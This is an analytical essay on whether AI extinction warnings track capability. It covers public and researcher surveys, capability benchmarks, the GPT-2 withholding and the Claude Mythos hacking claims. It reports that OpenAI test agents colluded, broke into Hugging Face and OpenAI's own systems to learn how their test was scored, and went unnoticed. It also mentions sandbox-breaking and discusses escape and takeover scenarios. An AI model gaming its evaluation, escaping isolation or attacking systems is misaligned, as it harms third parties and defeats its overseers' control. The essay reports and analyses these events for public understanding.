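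SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News survey in which YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Of these, 53% said somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Americans appear far more pessimistic than the researchers, whose median estimate is 10%, and more pessimistic than most of the executives whom critics accuse of frightening the public. But "somewhat likely" is vague. Some respondents probably meant only that extinction could happen, since few people who thought it more likely than not would carry on as normal.

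Experts are also more hopeful than the public about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. So dislike of the technology does not explain why researchers worry about extinction.

Neither the YouGov survey nor Pew's series to 2025 can show whether the warnings of September 2026 changed public opinion. There is one small survey of researchers from after the warnings, in which the website Cybernews questioned 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026 (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, "Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk"). Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another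 33% found it somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The Cybernews figure is higher than the 34% of AI Impacts respondents who preferred slower progress in December 2024, but this may not reflect a rise because the questions were different and Cybernews surveyed only 103 researchers. Even if it chose them at random, the margin of error is almost ten percentage points. Of those 103 researchers, 48.5% still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

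## Whether concern rose when capability rose

If the warnings are a response to growing capability, concern should have risen as AI systems became more powerful. Surveys are too infrequent to test this well, since the last large one was conducted among researchers in December 2024. Letters, speeches and government policies have exact dates, so they can be compared more closely with the measured progress of AI. The most useful periods for this test are those in which capability and concern diverged.

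### What AI systems could do, and when

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours. The model usually finishes them several times faster.

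*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. It put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 320 minutes, a roughly ninetyfold increase. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with that increase. By May, the tasks were too short to measure the best models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that length.

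Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 143, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162. The pace changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

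Britain's AI Security Institute, which measures hacking separately, estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% success was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability* quotes the institute as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

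All of these measures rose steeply, but they overlap, since each relies heavily on technical problems whose answers a computer can check. The institute has only six hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and its simulated company networks have no active defenders. The results are good evidence of rapid progress on these kinds of tasks, but much weaker evidence about anything as broad as taking control of a society.

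### Capability, money and attention

In the blog post *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) observes that extinction risk has returned to the news just as AI companies are about to sell shares and their products are taking off. This timing is the main difficulty, because it means that a correlation between capability and concern proves little.

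The available measures of concern have faults too. Counts of views and internet searches include people who find the warnings laughable. An open letter lists people who agreed to sign someone else's text, and officials respond to elections as well as evidence in their speeches. The last column of this table is therefore a judgement based on dated statements, not a measurement.

| Period | Best score on Epoch's index | Anthropic's valuation | Extinction warnings |
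|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | No comparable systems | Not yet founded | Spread after Bostrom's book, with help from famous scientists |
| March to November 2023 | 126, level after GPT-4 | About $4 billion | Frequent from companies, researchers and governments |
| January 2024 to March 2025 | 126 to 145 | About $18 billion to $61 billion | Fade from company and government statements, but continue among researchers and some employees |
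| September 2025 to September 2026 | 150 to 167 | Up to $2 trillion in the planned share sale | Return, then reach a mass audience |

In the last period everything rose at once, so it can't separate the explanations. The earlier periods are more informative.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Extinction warnings spread in 2014 and 2015 while AI systems were weak. The best programs could label photographs and learn to play old Atari games. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk compared building it to "summoning the demon", and Bill Gates said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. Most specialists were calmer. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, likened fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

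The writer Mark O'Connell spent months interviewing people who were afraid of AI for a book published in 2017. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls that AI was then "basically an abstract notion", although some of the people he met worked in the field and thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. He didn't believe them. His recollection is useful because he had no reason then or now to flatter them.

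The level of capability clearly did not cause this wave of concern. Its rate of growth might have contributed, since programs had become much better at recognising images after 2012 and Google had paid a reported $500 million or more for DeepMind in January 2014. But a persuasive book and a few celebrities can raise concern without any new AI system, and the simplest explanation for this wave is *Superintelligence*, which Nick Bostrom published in July 2014 and Musk recommended to his followers within weeks.

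The promotional explanation also fits 2014 poorly. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* challenges the extinction story as one that the AI industry imposed. But hardly any AI industry existed in 2014, and the most vocal people warning of extinction included a cosmologist and a philosopher.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

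On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it alongside Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

Those three executives endorsed a text that named the danger and asked nothing of them, but none had signed the pause letter, which asked them to stop work. Both a cynic and someone afraid of helping a less careful rival might do that, so it is weak evidence of whether they believed the warning. It does show that their concern had not made them willing to stop. Musk's signature on the letter is also weak evidence of belief, because he had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month and would have gained from a pause by its competitors.

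Governments soon took up the subject. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address that September. At a November summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, accepting that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The timing fits the capability explanation only if people were reacting, months later, to a leap in capability. GPT-4 scored about 13 points higher than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI was offering in June 2023. The next model to set a record in Epoch's series, Claude 3 Opus, came out in February 2024 and scored 126.5, a third of a point more than GPT-4 and well within the margin of error. So nearly all the letters, hearings and summits of 2023 took place while the best available model stayed about as good as it had been in March. A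 delayed reaction is plausible, since people have to use a system before it frightens them, and a summit takes months to arrange. But ChatGPT's commercial success began in the same winter, and a delayed reaction to that would have had the same timing.

### The lull of 2024 and early 2025

Over the next fifteen months, the index rose by 18 points, more than the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Anthropic's valuation more than tripled. If either capability or fundraising drove extinction warnings in any simple way, we would expect the companies to have issued more of them.

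The heads of AI companies issued fewer warnings as capability rose. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that he favoured an agency to license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told another that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The long essays that he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in autumn 2024 were mostly about prosperity and cures. Governments changed their tone as well. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the successor to the one at Bletchley, US Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

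The lull was gradual and partial. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies still promised to set limits for severe risks, so the change is clearest after Donald Trump's election that November. Amodei called the Paris meeting a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to the dangers. Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute, kept working on those dangers. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which addresses the worry about losing control of AI systems by testing whether they can copy themselves without human help.

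People with less power over company statements kept warning. In June 2024 thirteen current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter in which they asked for the right to warn the public and named human extinction as a possible outcome. Hinton used the publicity from his Nobel Prize that autumn to repeat his fears. The median extinction estimate among researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was higher than a year earlier, though a few changed answers might account for the rise.

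Concern among researchers held steady or grew as capability rose, while the companies' public concern changed with the political climate. This divergence is some of the best evidence on the dispute. OpenAI raised money at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024 and at $300 billion the following spring without relying on talk of extinction, so investors evidently didn't need to hear it. That counts against the idea that the warnings exist to attract capital. It fits the idea that companies publicize sincere fear when it suits them and say less about it when it doesn't. But a frightened executive might also keep quiet because nobody in Washington was listening, and we can't tell from public statements alone whether the reason was that or convenience.

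### People who changed their minds

Hinton is the best-known researcher to have changed his mind. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He gave his reasons in interviews that month. He said GPT-4 knew far more than any person even though it had perhaps a trillion connections and the brain has a hundred trillion, which suggested to him that it had a better way of learning. He also said that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it immediately, which people cannot do.

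Bengio similarly told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had once expected human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but now thought it might take only years or a couple of decades. He has written that he knew the arguments about catastrophic risk earlier but did not take them seriously enough, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work.

In the summer of 2025, Amodei told Big Technology (2025) that he had "wanted to say those things more forcefully, more publicly" because powerful systems were getting closer. He was then predicting that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, opposing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and calling for limits on chip exports to China. None of these is a warning of extinction, though he also told Axios that year that there was a 25% chance things would go really badly.

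One weakness of such accounts is that people explaining a change of mind tend to choose a reason that reflects well on them, and "I looked at the evidence" sounds better than "my friends became frightened" or "my company grew". Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion during the months when Amodei became more forceful. Amodei, who calls himself one of the most bullish people about AI progress, may have spoken up because the danger was nearer, because people had begun to listen to him, or because talking about AI progress also promotes his product. He probably couldn't tell how much each reason influenced him.

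Older statements provide a partial check. In 2015 The New Yorker reported a conversation in which Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, which supports his account of his earlier timeline. But in the same conversation he counted himself among the "hopeless" and predicted that governments would use the technology to terrorise people, so he was already pessimistic before GPT-4. Bengio told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that people were greatly overestimating the progress of AI, which also fits his account. Amodei, by contrast, became more vocal without becoming measurably more pessimistic. On a podcast in 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, and the 25% he gave two years later was the top of that range.

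Paul Christiano is a more recent case. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to make it safe, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was already worried in April 2023, when he published a 22% estimate for an AI takeover. Like Hinton and Bengio, he appears to have mainly changed his view of how soon the danger could arrive.

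Researchers who become worried about AI also get more news coverage than those whose views stay the same. LeCun saw the same systems arrive as the two researchers who shared his Turing Award, and he still thinks the danger is remote. For most of that time he worked for Meta, which had its own reasons to play down the risk. A fair survey of whether researchers grew more concerned would have to include those whose views didn't change after they saw GPT-4.

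### The Hugging Face break-in and the alarm of 2026

Concern began to return before the events of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller in September 2025, and in October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. As in 2014, a book helped to start the rise in concern, but this time ordinary programmers were already using AI agents for tasks that would have taken them hours.

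Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Its main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the agents also got into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. A Senate inquiry and a pause in some of OpenAI's training followed.

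This incident could cause alarm in its own right. A weaker model could not have done the same, but these models would have earned the same benchmark scores had they stayed inside the test. In July, people learned that a leading company could lose track of hundreds of its own agents, which concerns control more than ability. An engineer who read METR's findings might reasonably become more afraid without changing any forecast of how fast AI will improve.

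Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) feature the incident prominently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* and write that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet as early as May. Because they are defending a thesis and selling a book, METR is the better source on what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI did not choose when the public would hear of it. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that OpenAI staged or welcomed the episode to show off.

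The incident alone cannot explain the public reaction, because the mass alarm came in September. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that many earlier attempts to raise the alarm had failed to catch on with the public. He thinks the break-in and OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had made people more receptive by the time Jacob Coxon resigned. He also lists "fear sells" as a cause of the reaction.

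His comparison has some support. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike was far more senior than Coxon, and newspapers covered his resignation, but far fewer than 110 million people read his posts. Coxon's similar act drew a much larger response after two years of progress and one serious accident. Other things differed too, including Evan Hubinger's blunt reply and the approaching share sale, so this evidence is only suggestive.

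Officials also became more alarmed, though often about risks other than extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Axios reported in September that he was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* reports that in December he called AI a "national emergency", and that the US National Security Agency described recent developments as "a significant threat" to information security. The agency was worried about AI breaking the encryption that protects banks and governments, so counting its statement as an extinction warning would overstate how much agreement there is.

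### Why a nearer date raises the risk

People can become more worried without learning anything new about how dangerous superhuman AI would be. Suppose that only superhuman AI could cause the catastrophe in question. Then:

risk by a given date = chance that superhuman AI arrives by then × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The risk of catastrophe is then 2%. If rapid progress raises the chance of arrival to 50%, the risk rises to 5%, even though nobody has learned anything new about alignment.

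| What changes | Chance of arrival by the date | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Risk by the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Faster progress | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Faster progress, with better safety methods | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Faster progress, with less time to prepare | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |

Growing capability could rationally raise concern by leading people to expect advanced AI sooner, even if their estimate of the risk stays the same. This matches the accounts of people who became concerned, which are mostly about when advanced AI will arrive. It also fits the 2022 and 2023 surveys, between which the expected date moved closer but the estimated risk did not change.

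Growing capability also cannot justify an extinction estimate on its own. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. If he thinks superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, he must put the chance that it would kill everyone above 20%. Even if he were certain it would arrive, he would have to put that chance above 10%. Charts of time horizons don't measure that chance, so the estimate has to come from a view about alignment. Christiano, for example, told readers in September that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

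Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, reject the second row of the table. In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they wrote that forecasters imagine capability increasing while safety stays the same, and called this "hopelessly unrealistic" because companies make their systems more controllable and reliable as part of ordinary product development, since products that ignore instructions don't sell. If they are right, the third row is the better description, and a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4% would be enough to cancel the effect of faster progress.

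The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against relying on commercial incentives to keep AI under control, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to control its agents and they still attacked another company. But one failure during a test doesn't show whether control is improving more slowly than capability overall. To find out, we would need to track how often such failures happen, relative to the amount of work agents do, over several generations of models.

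The first factor is also uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and is very worried about the technology, wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, or might not. He doesn't give a probability for either outcome. A reader who considers only the first possibility will overstate the risk.

### From benchmark scores to extinction

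Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a normal technology, though they also use "normal" for things as disruptive as electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Their position is compatible with rising benchmark scores. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, expect existing benchmarks to reach their ceiling by 2028 while AI systems keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

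Part of that forecast is coming true early, since METR and the AI Security Institute had both run out of sufficiently hard tasks by spring 2026. Whether the part about real-world failure will hold is still open, but METR's research gives it some support. Agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and their results look substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does. These failures matter for extinction because a plan to defeat humanity would presumably have many steps. An agent that succeeds at each of twenty steps 95% of the time completes all twenty only 36% of the time. An agent that can try again, or run a thousand copies of itself, does much better, so unreliability is a weaker protection than it first appears.

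In autumn 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* objected that the public debate allowed only two positions, that extinction is imminent or that the people warning of it are lying. It proposes that the warnings are sincere but wrong, and argues that AI amplifies dangers societies already neglect. As an example, it cites a 2019 report, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that preparing would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Governments largely did not spend that money before or after Covid.

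Benthall's blog post defines risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. More capable AI raises the probability of a hazard. Vaccines, backups and well-defended networks reduce vulnerability, which capability benchmarks don't measure. So even someone who is sure that AI will make it easier to design a virus cannot estimate the death toll from benchmark scores alone.

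The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, that intelligence is not a single quantity that can increase without limit, and that any intelligent system must still learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander thinks sceptics use such points to avoid the obvious. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He adds that Pinker has doubted the next step since GPT-2, in 2019. This is a strong argument that capability will keep growing, because the doubters' record is poor, but it is not evidence about whether the result would kill anyone.

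Gary Marcus questions the step from superintelligence to extinction. He accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually and that Coxon's former colleagues really are afraid. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligence with a motive to take over would kill every human. He argues that people would fight back, and he thinks those giving the warnings know very little about war. When he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he found the chapters on how extinction would happen the least convincing.

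His objection means the estimate must also include the chance that an escape kills everyone. Suppose superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving and then a 10% chance of escaping human control. If escape always means extinction, the risk of extinction is 5%. If some people survive nine out of ten escapes, the risk is 0.5%, though most of the escapes with survivors would still be terrible. Christiano wrote that most people could die, which allows for survivors.

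Yudkowsky usually answers that someone playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed extinction scenario as proof of safety. But it assumes that an AI, like the grandmaster, is already trying to win and has the means to do it, and Marcus disputes both assumptions.

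## Company warnings that were later checked

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction. The ten years in Evan Hubinger's estimate have barely begun, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast. But outsiders can test the narrower claims AI companies make about danger, such as that a model can write convincing fake news or break into computers. If a company had made up those dangers, its extinction warnings would deserve less trust.

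Two company warnings come up repeatedly in the argument about hype. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking.

### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or faked content on social media, and produce spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

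OpenAI's post was a mild warning by later standards and did not mention extinction. OpenAI admitted that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable sample only about half the time even on familiar subjects, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. The researchers called their decision an experiment, were "not sure" it was right, and expected that others could reproduce the model. The Guardian went further, suggesting in its headline that the text generator might be "too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI's post did not contain.

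Researchers disagreed about the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was doubtful about "all the fanfare", while Jack Clark of OpenAI said the company was setting a precedent for more powerful systems.

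OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Before then, it let outside institutions study the full model. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had reproduced the full model.

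When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI did the looking itself and admitted that it could not know of every threat. The finding was also mostly about the smaller models, since the public had not yet had the full one. Fake text works best when nobody notices it, so some misuse could have been missed.

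### A false alarm or a precaution

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, considers the GPT-2 warning a false alarm. In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, she writes that OpenAI eventually distributed the software and nothing happened, except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. That attention was useful to OpenAI, which ended both its February and November posts by saying that it was hiring. In July 2019, with the full model still unreleased, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. But OpenAI had no product to sell until 2020, and the dates alone don't show that GPT-2's fame led Microsoft to invest.

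The defence is that people should judge a precaution by what the company knew at the time. Suppose releasing a model has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and waiting nine months would prevent that harm but cause 2 units of its own. The expected harm from releasing immediately is 5 units, so waiting is the better choice, even though 19 times out of 20 nothing bad would have happened. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) defends OpenAI's staged release on similar grounds, arguing that it leaves time to study the risks and benefits of each model size before releasing the next.

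People can use this reasoning to excuse any warning that comes to nothing, so it helps to check whether the specific fear came true. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its models to produce text, though it thought this had gained them little audience. The warning about GPT-2 was premature rather than absurd, because people did eventually misuse language models much as OpenAI had predicted, but five years later and with far better models.

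### The claims about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic made a much stronger claim that was also easier to test. *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

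Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and kept most of the flaws secret until somebody could fix them, but it published cryptographic hashes for many of the secret ones. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone check that the document matches when it appears later. Publishing the hashes therefore committed Anthropic to details that could embarrass it.

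Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June.

Sam Altman called the launch of Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. That figure matches the value of what Anthropic was giving away. Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which had held back GPT-2 for similar reasons. Olson also suspected marketing, with a share sale approaching,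 but conceded that it was hard to judge the warnings without insight into the model.

### What the AI Security Institute found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no stake in Anthropic's sales, built two simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One represents a small company, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other includes industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave the April results, and AISI reported on a newer version of the model in May.

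| Model | Company network taken over | Industrial network taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best | 0 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May test | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | 3 of 10 | None |

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the table doesn't prove that the newer version was better than the older one at attacking the company network. The average progress per attempt is more informative. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

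AISI noted that its staff had told the model to attack and given it network access, that the simulated networks had no active defenders, and that the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI could run the tests only because Anthropic allowed it to, and Brian Judge's complaint that the institute had no early access to Mythos 5.1 shows how much that permission matters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports, however, that AISI tested the next version before release.

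Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, many of them run by other organisations. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models equal. Epoch thinks they were partly right, because some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

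These tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Most of the headlines were about finding flaws, and Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in that. In May, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but those organisations had also begun to search much harder, with free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

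The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, went further than Epoch and said that the latest models' hacking skills followed a longstanding trend. The companies' own association, perhaps to reassure officials, was playing down a jump that an outside group could measure, which counts against the idea that AI companies always exaggerate danger.

### The software flaws

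AISI could not check the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found in other people's software. On 22 May Anthropic published figures for its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Experts, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic therefore lowered its estimate of high or critical flaws to about 3,900.

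The software's maintainers rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the findings for which both ratings were public. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was one of the best-known sceptics. He never got the access to Mythos Preview he had been promised, so somebody else ran it on curl for him in the spring. It reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Bubbles.town quotes him as concluding that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Curl is an unusually hard test, since experts and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly.

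In November Anthropic sent Stenberg 45 more reports from a new scanning service. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He found the reports of high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so these results may not reflect Mythos. As with the earlier reports, though, most of the problems are real, but many matter less than Claude's labels suggest.

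Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities, has tracked Project Glasswing since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives his count for November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, had made 7,349 public, and had marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained of the same gap in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), where he called something about the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

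The small number of fixes is poor evidence that the flaws are imaginary, because someone has to check each finding, report it to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and wait for a repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that as of October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by hand. The ledger also covers only Anthropic's open-source scans, not what its partners found in their own products. Mozilla says it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed does count against Anthropic's more hopeful claim that early access would give defenders time to repair the software.

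Early counts can also mislead by being too low. Nine days after the launch, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that VulnCheck could trace only one entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities to the project. VulnCheck counted 126 in July and 442 in November.

### Whether the attacks came

Anthropic had also feared that the new model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, according to Fortune (2026). The evidence so far gives little support to this forecast. VulnCheck (2026) looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, and attackers had used 14 of them in the first half of the year, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. Attackers had used two of the 442 vulnerabilities from Glasswing by November. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, saw more attacks involving AI in the first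 half of the year, but in most of them AI helped with familiar methods.

Anthropic can answer that criminals didn't have the model, which is why the attacks didn't come. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 partly tests that answer, because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch notes that the launch caused no catastrophe. This suggests that Anthropic overestimated the immediate danger, although a few months without a catastrophe can't rule out a rare one. The half-year figures also stop just before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No criminal was involved, but Hugging Face had real defences, unlike AISI's simulations.

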